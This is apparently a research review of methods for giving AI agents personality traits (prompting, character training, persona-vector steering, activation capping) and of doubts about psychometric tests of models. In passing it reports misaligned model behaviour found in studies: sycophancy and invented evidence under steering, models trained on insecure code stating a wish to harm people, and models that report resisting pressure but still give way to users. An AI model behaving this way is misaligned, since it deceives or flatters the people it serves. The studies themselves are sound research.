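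The 984 human evaluations are weaker evidence than they might appear, because they cover only ten dialogues per method. If every evaluator got one more dialogue wrong, a method's score would fall by ten points. The five-point gap between prompting and FATE-5 could therefore easily be chance, but the gap of more than 50 points in naturalness between prompting and steering is too large to be easily explained by chance.

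The judge models' results show a clearer advantage for FATE-5 over prompting, but part of that may be due to a poor prompt. In a separate test on Llama, Cho and colleagues used a different prompt that listed the trait values with a short description of each. It scored 69.0% for accuracy and 46.2 for naturalness, compared with 63.7% and 39.4 for the prompt in the table. FATE-5 scored 75.3% and 43.0, so the better prompt produced weaker traits than FATE-5 but slightly more natural dialogue.

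FATE-5's advantage is greatest when the exact value matters. On two questionnaires it was not trained on, its scores typically missed their targets by 8.9 to 12.4 points out of 100, while prompting missed by 18.0 to 25.4. Steering missed by 26.8 to 28.8, hardly better than always guessing 50, which would miss by 28.9. Steering could make one agent noticeably more anxious than another without bringing either close to the requested level.

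Training on questionnaire items helps a model with other questionnaires, especially the BFI-2, which is a revision of a test in the training set. It also helped the model express the trait in conversation. When Cho and colleagues left the questionnaire items out of the training, judges identified the trait correctly in only 51.3% of dialogues, about the rate expected from guessing.

### Making the trait the default

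An agent prompted to play a character can drop it when told to stop. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wanted traits that would survive such an instruction, so they trained three small models to take on 11 characters. One character, a timid and over-apologetic assistant that keeps asking for reassurance, is close to the submissive pole of authority.

Each character had a *constitution* of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. For DPO, the larger model's answers were the preferred replies and the small model's were the rejected ones.

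The second stage is the main novelty. The partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, including Wikipedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on this text to fill in details of the character that a short constitution leaves out.

To test how robust each method was, the researchers told the models to ignore any role-play and answer naturally, then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the character. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuned models were the most robust on average.

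In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued after the prompt "Tell me more". Versions of the three base models trained with DPO alone scored .79, .66 and .84, where 1 is perfect recognition of the character. Versions also trained on self-written text scored .95, .86 and .95, so the extra stage evidently helped the models return to the character after a reply that lacked it.

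Maiya and colleagues also report that a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, rated the trained models' replies as more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred replies used in training, so its ratings may have been biased towards text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues recommend checks by human raters and other judge models.

They conclude that the training has little or no effect on general ability, except for a character designed to mislead people. Their scores support this for general knowledge but not entirely for truthfulness. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with a loving character and to 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing. These drops are several times the margin of error and fit the loss of accuracy that other researchers have found in models trained to be warm. The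 same two versions gained about ten points on a test of common-sense reasoning, so the effect on ability was mixed.

### Finding the direction of optimism

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave the name *persona vector* to a direction in this space along which a trait becomes stronger.

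Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed this method to find a vector for optimism. One set of instructions told the model that "Your responses should be optimistic and highlight the potential for positive outcomes", and an opposite set asked for pessimism. The model answered 20 questions under five versions of each instruction. A judge model discarded replies that were incoherent or did not express the trait. Wu and Henriksson then averaged the activations for each pole and subtracted one average from the other:

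v = average of h over optimistic replies − average of h over pessimistic replies

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply. To steer, the program adds a multiple of v at that layer each time the model processes a token:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the reply more optimistic, and a negative one makes it more pessimistic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using a negative α to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

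Researchers can also use the vector to read a trait without changing it. They calculate how far the activations lie along the direction, which is called the projection:

p = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |v| is the length of v.

Suppose a model had only two activations. Two optimistic replies lie at (4, 5) and (6, 7), so their average is (5, 6). Two pessimistic ones lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The persona vector is

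v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The optimistic average has a projection of (5 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 7.8, and the pessimistic one has a projection of 2.8.

The agent starts a reply at (2, 1). Its projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.0, so it is gloomier than the pessimistic average. With α = 1, the program moves it to (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), which has a projection of 7.0, close to the optimistic average. With α = 2, the program moves it to (8, 9), which has a projection of 12.0, well beyond either of the optimistic replies. The model has never produced a real reply from there, which may be why strong steering often gives strange text.

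### What steering does to optimism and to everything else

Zeng, Emami and Choi (*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 2026) steered two models toward 53 traits, including optimism and assertiveness, and used a judge model to score the results from 0 to 100. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b already scored 76.0 for optimism, and the strongest steering setting added 10.3 points. Steering raised this model's optimism much less than it raised traits that its developers had presumably discouraged, such as exaggeration and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

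*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise reports that steering amplified made-up facts and sycophancy more than prompting did. A designer who wants a gloomy agent may therefore be able to steer further than one who wants a cheerful agent. Zeng and colleagues did not test this for optimism. They ran no systematic tests with negative multiples, and the low end of their optimism scale was realism, not pessimism. A vector from realism to optimism may point in a quite different direction from one that starts at pessimism, even if both have the same label.

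The charity agents need several traits at once, and Zeng and colleagues have the most direct evidence on combining traits. They steered Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of 19 traits, adding both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs both traits remained strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. All 40 of these failures were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default, a failure rate of one third. Some of the interference may occur because adding two full-strength vectors usually moves the activations further than adding one.

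Steering can also reduce the quality of an answer. Wu and Henriksson had three steered models answer school questions in science and English, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward the seven traits changed the average score by .172, and steering toward humour lowered it by .420. Steering the same model toward the opposite poles, including seriousness and factual accuracy, also lowered its scores. The steered models invented evidence, contradicted themselves and sometimes left planning notes in their answers. The lower scores after steering toward factual accuracy suggest that the vectors changed more than the manner of the answers.

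Steering hardly hurt the larger Qwen3-32B's performance. Its scores changed by an average of .021, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But when Wu and Henriksson used the model as a grader, steering it toward optimism raised the average score it gave from .709 to .732, a small increase but the largest that any trait produced in this model.

Detecting a trait seems to be easier than setting it. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), earlier researchers found that linear directions for the Big Five worked well for detecting traits but less well for steering. This makes sense in the two-dimensional example. A direction can separate optimistic replies from pessimistic ones even if the two groups also differ in other ways, such as length or formality, but adding the vector changes those other features too.

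### Why traits shift together

Persona vectors can overlap, so adding one can unintentionally change another trait. Suppose authority lies along the first axis of the two-dimensional model. Adding the optimism vector (3, 4) then also raises the authority reading by 3. The Big Five directions overlap in real models too, according to research cited in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*.

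Some of the overlap has a recognisable pattern. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The first direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as consultant and evaluator, and the model's default Assistant was close to the professional end. They call a closely related direction, from the average role to the default Assistant, the *Assistant Axis*.

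In a repeat of the analysis with 240 traits, the main direction again seemed to measure resemblance to the Assistant. "Conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at one end, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" were at the other. If a vector for pessimism points partly toward "bitter", an agent steered along it may also become less calm and methodical. When steered strongly away from the Assistant, Qwen 3 32B, which had been told that it was an economist, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo.

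In Qwen and Llama, a third, weaker direction ran roughly from intuitive to analytical roles. In Llama, idealists and evangelists were at one end and mathematicians and robots at the other. This direction resembles reasoning style, which none of the trait models built for agents includes. Lu and colleagues did not find the direction in Gemma, and they are unsure how to interpret it.

They also tested a gentler kind of steering, which they call *activation capping*. The program intervenes only when the projection falls below a chosen minimum τ:

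h′ = h − u × min(h · u − τ, 0)

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1. In the two-dimensional example, u = (.6, .8), and the reply at (2, 1) has a projection of 2. With a minimum of 5, the program adds 3u and moves the reply to (3.8, 3.4), where the projection is 5. A reply that already has a projection of 7 stays as it is. When Lu and colleagues capped the Assistant Axis at several layers, harmful replies to prompts that assign a malicious role fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability did not drop. The same formula could keep a fundraising agent above a minimum of optimism, but Lu and colleagues did not test it on individual traits.

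Marks and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why traits shift together. In their persona selection model, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. Their best-known evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code. After this training, some of the models generated statements about wanting to harm people, although the training examples contained no such statements. A person who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely.

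On this account, training an agent on gloomy replies could also make it timid or bitter, because people who write gloomy replies often have those traits too. *Open Character Training* reports a milder case, in which the constitutions describe only the traits that Maiya and colleagues wanted, but training also made the models less likely to choose opposing traits. For example, training with a constitution for a loving character reduced arrogance.

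The explanation also suggests a way to limit the spread. When developers changed the training prompts to ask openly for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. BIG5-CHAT's training instructions also state openly what is wanted, by naming the trait and its level. If the persona selection model is right, Li and colleagues trained a model to be good at playing a neurotic character on request rather than to be neurotic itself.

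Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide some support for the idea that later training selects from characters the model already has. They extracted vectors for four traits from early versions of the model OLMo 3. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the model's initial training, and they could still steer the finished assistant. Humour took much longer to develop than evil, perhaps because it requires more skill with language.

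Selection cannot explain everything, however. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models also picked up arbitrary quirks from characters in their training stories, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. No familiar type of person does this, so the training must have attached the habit in some other way. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They add that current methods may detect what a model reuses from its initial training more easily than what it learned later, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

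### Prompting, training and steering compared

| Method | Access needed | Precision | Side effects | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the prompt | good in large models, uneven in small ones | usually the most natural dialogue, but sometimes exaggerated | weak when a user tells the agent to drop the role |
| Training | the parameters and many examples | best with numerical targets, as in FATE-5 | can shift other traits and test scores | strongest, because the trait needs no reminder |
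| Steering | the activations while the model runs | clear direction, poor control of the amount | unnatural text and worse answers, mainly in small models | acts on every token while switched on, but not equally robust in every model |

Most of the evidence for training and steering comes from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Small models follow personality prompts least well, so these experiments probably make prompting look worse than it would in a larger model. In BIG5-CHAT's 70-billion-parameter model, a plain instruction produced nearly the full range of questionnaire scores. Prompting may be the only option for a charity that rents a commercial model, because it usually has no access to the activations.

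## The view that test scores do not reveal a trait

Much of the evidence that prompting, training and steering can set a trait comes from questionnaires. Sceptics accept that these methods change the scores but doubt that a score reveals more than how the model answers that questionnaire. They argue that the answers don't fall into the five dimensions of human personality, that models often act differently from how they describe themselves, and that the format of the test accounts for most of the differences between models.

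### Why good items do not make a good dimension

Human questionnaires contain items such as "I leave my belongings around", which make no sense for a program without belongings. The tests may therefore give poor results with models only because the questions are bad. To check this, Zierahn first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for *content validity*, meaning that the items are relevant to the trait and suit whoever answers them. The items that psychologists had written for people did not have adequate content validity, but items adapted for language models could. Zierahn then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

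The five dimensions still did not appear. Four of them merged into one, with correlations of .92 or higher. If four scores all correlate at .92, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × .92 = 3.76 out of a possible 4. A single factor then accounts for 94% of their variation, and such answers give a researcher no reason to treat it as four traits.

Content validity is judged one item at a time, whereas a dimension depends on how answers vary across respondents. Suppose some developers train their agents hard to be both cheerful and diligent, and others do less of this training. Even if an item about cheerfulness and an item about diligence were both clear, and every agent answered them accurately, the two items would rank the agents in nearly the same order. Better wording wouldn't separate the two traits, because they vary together in these agents.

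Something like this may have happened with the 244 models. When Zierahn compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the tuning seemed to have shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. Differences between models also accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, which leaves little for a factor analysis to analyze. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports similarly close scores for three models from one developer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 on agreeableness, while people averaged 3.66, with a standard deviation of .72.

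Zierahn's result contradicts Serapio-García and colleagues less than it seems to. They got GPT-4o to keep the five traits apart, but their respondents were 50 characters that one model played, whereas Zierahn's were different models. A model may be able to play a conscientious but disagreeable character even if hardly any model is like that by default. Zierahn's result therefore casts more doubt on comparisons between models' default personalities than on persona prompts. But persona prompts don't always produce the five-factor structure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, could not recover it from older models told to play particular personality types.

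### Six conditions, none fully met

Zierahn and colleagues also argue on conceptual grounds that language models fully meet none of their six conditions for a human trait, such as stability over time and consistency across situations. They compared each condition with the published research on language models.

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. Most studies find the same socially desirable profile across models, which is fairly strong evidence that models don't differ much. It is also easy to accept that test items written for humans describe models badly, and models often refuse to answer them. The evidence on internal factors and on behaviour is mixed. Some researchers found that personality prompts changed a model's essays or its willingness to take risks, while others found that self-reports failed to predict honesty or social bias. "Not fully met" can mean either that models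 clearly fail a condition or that nobody has tested it properly.

Whether test scores are consistent depends partly on what counts as the individual. Zierahn and colleagues' evidence against consistency includes the many studies in which models changed their answers after a prompt assigned them a personality. Those changes are a failure of consistency if the individual is the model, but they are expected if it is the agent, meaning the model together with its persona prompt, because a new prompt then makes a new agent. On either reading, it is a problem if scores change when someone rewords a question without changing the persona.

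### What models report and what they do

A trait should also help to predict conduct. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They then adapted tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits in people:

- To measure risk-taking, they had the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
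- To measure social bias, they had it pair names from two social groups with attributes such as "good" and "bad".
- To measure honesty, they asked factual questions and had the model rate its confidence twice, once when answering and once on review. They compared the first rating with the model's accuracy and with the second rating.
- To measure sycophancy, they posed moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, then posed them again with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether the model changed its mind.

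About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that psychologists expect in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, 64% went in the expected direction in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

This part of the study was a hard test to pass. The researchers calculated the directions for one model at a time, and each model's scores varied only because they changed the default prompt, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Much of that variation is presumably noise, so a slightly higher agreeableness score in one run is hardly a reason to expect more sycophancy in a separate conversation.

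Han and colleagues' experiment with personas is more convincing, because a persona prompt changes the scores a lot. They told the models to be agreeable in some runs, then tried to identify those runs from the results alone. In one comparison, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the agreeable persona by about 52 (the regression coefficient was 3.95, and e^3.95 ≈ 52). An extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which was not significant. Across three wordings of the persona, the largest coefficient for sycophancy was .32, an odds ratio of about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

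So the models called themselves agreeable but gave way to users about as often as before. Han and colleagues tested personas on only these two behaviours and used no reasoning models. Personality prompts can affect other behaviours. In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, Hedrih (2026) reports that agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation in experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the other traits had limited effect.

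Some of the same researchers later asked whether the Big Five was the wrong questionnaire. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviours weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Intentions predict behaviour better, with correlations of about .47. They therefore replaced items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with items like "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", and tested 11 models.

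When a model answered the items and did the task in the same conversation, the correlations for specific intentions and attitudes were respectable. The best Big Five correlations under the same conditions were .06 to .07. The picture changed when the task came in a separate conversation:

| Task | Same conversation (r) | Separate conversations (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
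| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

For sycophancy, the models reported similar intentions in both settings (r = .59), but their actual sycophancy in the two settings was uncorrelated (r = −.02). The questionnaire had apparently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A model that has just written that it will resist pressure still has that sentence in its context when the pressure comes. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers, even across conversations.

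Kocielnik and colleagues then tried 30 persona descriptions. These generally made the self-reports more consistent between conversations, but didn't link them to behaviour in any model where that link had been missing. A designer who wants to know whether a questionnaire predicts an agent's behaviour should therefore give the questionnaire and test the behaviour in separate conversations, since donors will never see the agent's answers.

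Users' impressions are another check on self-reports. In the 500-chatbot study by Zou and colleagues, the chatbots' questionnaire scores matched people's perceptions poorly and were only weakly related to the quality of the conversation. Some disagreement is normal, because people's self-ratings also differ from how others see them. But a chatbot's score is of little use to a designer if it predicts neither what users notice nor whether they like the result.

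In *Chatbots with personality?* (Mainz University, 2026), Körner, Osterholz and Egloff compared how seven models and 70 people described themselves in German. They questioned each model ten times, using rating scales and open questions about interests, hopes and behaviour under stress. The models gave fairly stable profiles and presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Ten human raters who read the open answers also tended to score the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability.

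Here the ratings and the self-reports agree, at least for models as a group. This agreement is weaker support for the questionnaires than it seems, because the raters were reading self-descriptions. If a model rates itself as calm and then writes that it handles stress calmly, both are self-reports. The raters could also tell whether the author was human or AI 83% of the time, often from the length and stilted language of the AI texts, so some may have rated their idea of a chatbot instead of the text.

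### Answers that follow the format instead of the question

Sühr and colleagues noticed that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. These models would score as extraverted on a test that included only items about being extraverted.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models has this source. They treat each answer as a mixture of the trait and a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item asks:

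answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias and ε is noise. For ordinary items k is 1, and for reversed items it is −1. The trait therefore pushes the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. If F is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and R the average for the reversed ones, before any rescoring, then

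θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Take the items "is talkative" and "is quiet", each rated from 1 to 5. A person who answers 4 and 2 gets a trait score of 3 + (4 − 2) / 2 = 4 and a bias score of (4 + 2) / 2 − 3 = 0. A model that answers 4 to both gets a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias score of 1.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with 56 models and 20,993 people. Among people, F and R for neuroticism correlated at −.82, so those who agreed that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool. Among models, the correlation was +.68. The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

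The bias can also make a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks for personality and risk-taking. On those with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was .85 to .96, which researchers would usually take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced ones it was around zero or below, and −.52 on one task. For the models, the share of reversed items predicted consistency almost perfectly (r = −.95), compared with −.41 for people.

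Neither reversing the order of the options nor showing or hiding earlier items removed the pattern. In all ten versions of the procedure, the correlation was between −.83 and −.95. Models' trouble with negation doesn't explain it either, since the result was much the same for reversed items without negation. The models also weren't just saying yes to everything, because some leaned toward the low end of the scale. The bias was weaker in the ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, but their average was still .23, compared with .48 for open models and .09 for the average person.

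Each model's bias was also stable, so a stable profile is not enough to show a trait. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable psychological profiles and concludes that models do not answer at random. That may be right, but a consistent preference for one end of the scale would also produce non-random answers, and the paper left tests of behaviour out of scope.

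The 81–90% is a share of the variance between models, however, so it can be high either because the bias is large or because the models' traits are nearly alike. As an invented example, suppose the bias has a standard deviation of .5 and the trait one of .2. The bias then accounts for .25 / (.25 + .04) = 86% of the variance. If persona prompts raise the trait's standard deviation to 1.5 and the bias stays the same, the bias's share falls to .25 / (.25 + 2.25) = 10%. Meyer and colleagues tested only models in their default state, so their result can't be assumed to hold for agents with strong persona prompts.

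*Social desirability* bias, the tendency to give answers that look good, is a separate problem. A model with this bias agrees that it is kind and disagrees that it is cruel. Balanced items don't catch this, because a kind respondent would give the same answers. The bias also seems to increase with capability, whereas response bias weakened in more capable models. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that, in a study of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2, larger and more recent models leaned further toward desirable answers.

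One remedy is to make the model choose which of two equally flattering statements describes it better, for example "I finish what I start" or "I comfort people who are upset". *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) builds such a test from 100 Big Five statements. An optimisation program selects 30 pairs, each with statements from two different traits, to minimise the largest gap in desirability within any pair.

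Test scores may also reflect memorisation of the tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and finds that they had memorised items from popular questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Cho and colleagues sensibly used different questionnaires for training and testing, but this doesn't rule out that both were in the language model's initial training data.

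### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of the tests can reply that a developer needs to check only the model that an agent will use, not language models in general. The study by Kocielnik and colleagues gives this some support. Self-reports remained substantially correlated with behaviour across separate conversations for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B (r = .65 and .66), but not for the other nine models. Such a check answers the objection about conduct for the model and behaviour tested, and a balanced questionnaire can show whether response bias is also a problem.

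Test scores have to be checked against behaviour, though. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested 17 models with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They found moderate reliability, but Kocielnik and colleagues describe the study's link between scores and behaviour as weak to negative. A developer also cannot assume that a result for one model holds for a related model. In the same-conversation test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average correlation of .75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −.53.

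The response-bias objection has a good answer when a persona prompt sets the trait. In the IPIP-NEO, between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-scored, so a model that answers 5 to everything scores at most .6 × 5 + .4 × 1 = 3.4. Serapio-García and colleagues raised one model's median extraversion score to nearly 5 on this questionnaire. Its answers must therefore have depended on the items' content, though a model could manage that just by understanding the prompt.

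Researchers can also assess a model without asking it about itself. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, use several observer agents to rate a model, much as psychologists ask a person's friends and colleagues. Others score the text or record what an agent does, which directly addresses the objection about self-description. But response bias can still affect these methods. Meyer and colleagues examined tasks that included choices between lotteries labelled A and B, and found that models were even more biased on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire. They warn that models used as raters may have the same problem. Researchers therefore need to vary which option comes first in behavioural tests and check model raters against human readers.

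Ratings by others don't resolve Zierahn's structural objection either. If observers give every polite, fluent agent high marks for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, their ratings will also merge into one factor.

A designer can avoid that objection by making a weaker claim, as Gu and colleagues do when they treat a trait as a pattern of words. The designer then needs only to show that the instruction reliably changes the text in the intended way, whether or not pessimism is one of five factors in models' self-descriptions. Zierahn and colleagues come close to recommending this. They want researchers to study how different response styles affect people's work with a model instead of asking whether the model "is" agreeable. They also allow that personality tests may provide useful terms for these styles, provided that someone tests whether the terms fit.

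On this view, the designer can no longer use the trait to predict untested behaviour. Knowing that a person is agreeable gives some idea of how they will act in a new situation, because studies of people have found which behaviours tend to go together. Prompted models may combine them differently. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares people and personality-prompted models in matched disputes and finds that the models showed patterns linked to their assigned traits, but often not the ones found in people. A charity can measure whether its submissive agent sounds submissive to donors, but it has to test separately whether the agent will back down when a donor tells it to stop asking for money.

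## Whether a trait lasts through a conversation and across situations

A charity may know that its pessimistic agent sounds pessimistic to one donor. It still has to find out whether the agent will sound that way to the next donor, or to the same donor ten messages later. There are four kinds of stability to check, and an agent can have one without the others:

- across repeated runs, when the agent gets the same message again in a new conversation
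- across turns, as one conversation goes on
- across tasks and roles, such as thanking a donor or handling a complaint
- across languages

### Three measures and an invented example

Suppose readers rate an agent's optimism from 1 to 5 (all the scores in this example are invented). The agent answers the same message in five separate conversations and scores 4.0, 4.4, 3.6, 4.2 and 3.8. The average ȳ is 4.0. The usual measure of stability across runs is the spread of the scores, expressed as a standard deviation:

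s = √(Σ(y − ȳ)² / (n − 1)) = √(.40 / 4) = .32

Now suppose the same five scores come from five turns of one conversation, in the order 4.4, 4.2, 4.0, 3.8, 3.6. The spread is still .32, but the agent is becoming steadily less optimistic. The slope over turns captures this:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)² = −2.0 / 10 = −.20

Here t is the turn number. The agent's score falls by a fifth of a point per turn and would reach the middle of the scale by turn 8.

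For tasks and roles, the question is how much of the variation lies between agents and how much lies within each one. Two agents might score as follows:

| Agent | Thanking a donor | Answering a complaint | Reporting a death | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pessimistic | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The six scores average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 10. If each agent scored its own average in every situation, the squared distances would add up to 6. So 60% of the variance is between the agents and 40% is within them. To measure stability across languages, a researcher can replace the three situations with three languages.

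The share does not show whether the gap between the agents is the same in every situation. If the optimistic agent had scored 3, 4 and 5 instead of 5, 4 and 3, the share would still be 60%. But the agent would be most cheerful when reporting a death, and it would sound no more optimistic than the pessimistic agent when thanking a donor. In the original table, the gap is two points in every situation. Researchers therefore need to look at the gaps as well as the share.

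*SPASM* (2026), a method for generating long persona dialogues, measures drift without scoring a trait. At set turns, the researchers ask the agent the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate its distance from the agent's first answer. This detects changes that a word count would miss, but it doesn't show their direction, so a pessimistic agent that became cheerful could get the same drift score as one that became despairing.

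### Repeated runs

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than 2 million questionnaire responses using the PERSIST test framework. They report 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters in the abstract, but list 29 models, including two versions of Claude, in the methods section. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness.

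In the main experiment, each model took the tests 250 times, with the questions in a different random order each time. The questions came one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context. The researchers set the temperature to 0 so the model always picked its most likely token and only the question order changed between runs.

Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above .3 per question. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in a tenth would have a standard deviation of .3. That is a lot of variation for a change that should make no difference, though it hardly amounts to a different personality. Some of it would also cancel out in a trait score, which averages about nine questions.

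How much the variation between repeated tests matters depends on the comparison. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5's trait scores had standard deviations between .16 and .37 over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory. People's scores differ from one another by .66 to .90, so the variation in GPT-5's scores is small by comparison. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differed by only .05 in extraversion, far less than either model's scores varied between runs.

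Reasoning made models' answers more variable, though Tosato and colleagues had expected it to make them steadier. GPT-OSS's answers varied more as its reasoning effort increased, and those of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more with reasoning mode on than off. Where the researchers could measure confidence, reasoning usually made the models more confident in each answer. The proposed explanation is that a model writes a different justification in each run and then answers accordingly. The temperature may also have contributed, because the researchers raised it to 0.6 for this comparison, and at that setting a model that reasons makes many more random choices before it answers.

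Including earlier turns in the context made the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable and the four larger models less variable. Those turns were questions from the same test, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model would vary over a long conversation with a donor.

The spread stayed about the same when the researchers rewrote items for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", so the instability isn't just a problem with human questionnaires. Models were steadier when playing a Buddhist monk than in their default assistant role, and less steady when playing a character with schizophrenia.

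These findings seem to contradict *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (2026), a review that calls reproducible, model-specific profiles the most robust result in this literature. Both can be true, because a model's average over many questions can be reproducible even if its individual answers vary. A designer can therefore trust an average over many runs more than a single test.

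### Turns

Early evidence of drift came from a 2024 study in which Li and other researchers (not the group behind BIG5-CHAT) had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 talk to itself. They found significant drift within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is based on attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when choosing the next one. As the conversation adds text, the persona prompt receives a smaller share of attention and loses influence.

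*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested newer models in long dialogues and found that their Big Five scores still drifted from those of the assigned persona toward those of the same model without a persona. The shift was strongest in dialogues with a goal, which include fundraising. It occurred even though the dialogues were well within the length the models could process.

Agents probably drift toward the traits that models show without a persona. Those models tend to score as agreeable and emotionally stable, so a gloomy or hostile agent probably has further to drift than a cheerful one.

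An agent's default manner also changes with the subject of conversation. Lu and colleagues tested models without a system prompt in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each subject area, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual Assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing. They moved much further from it when the user was working through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. A donor who writes about a dead pet may therefore draw an agent further from its usual manner than a donor who asks for a receipt.

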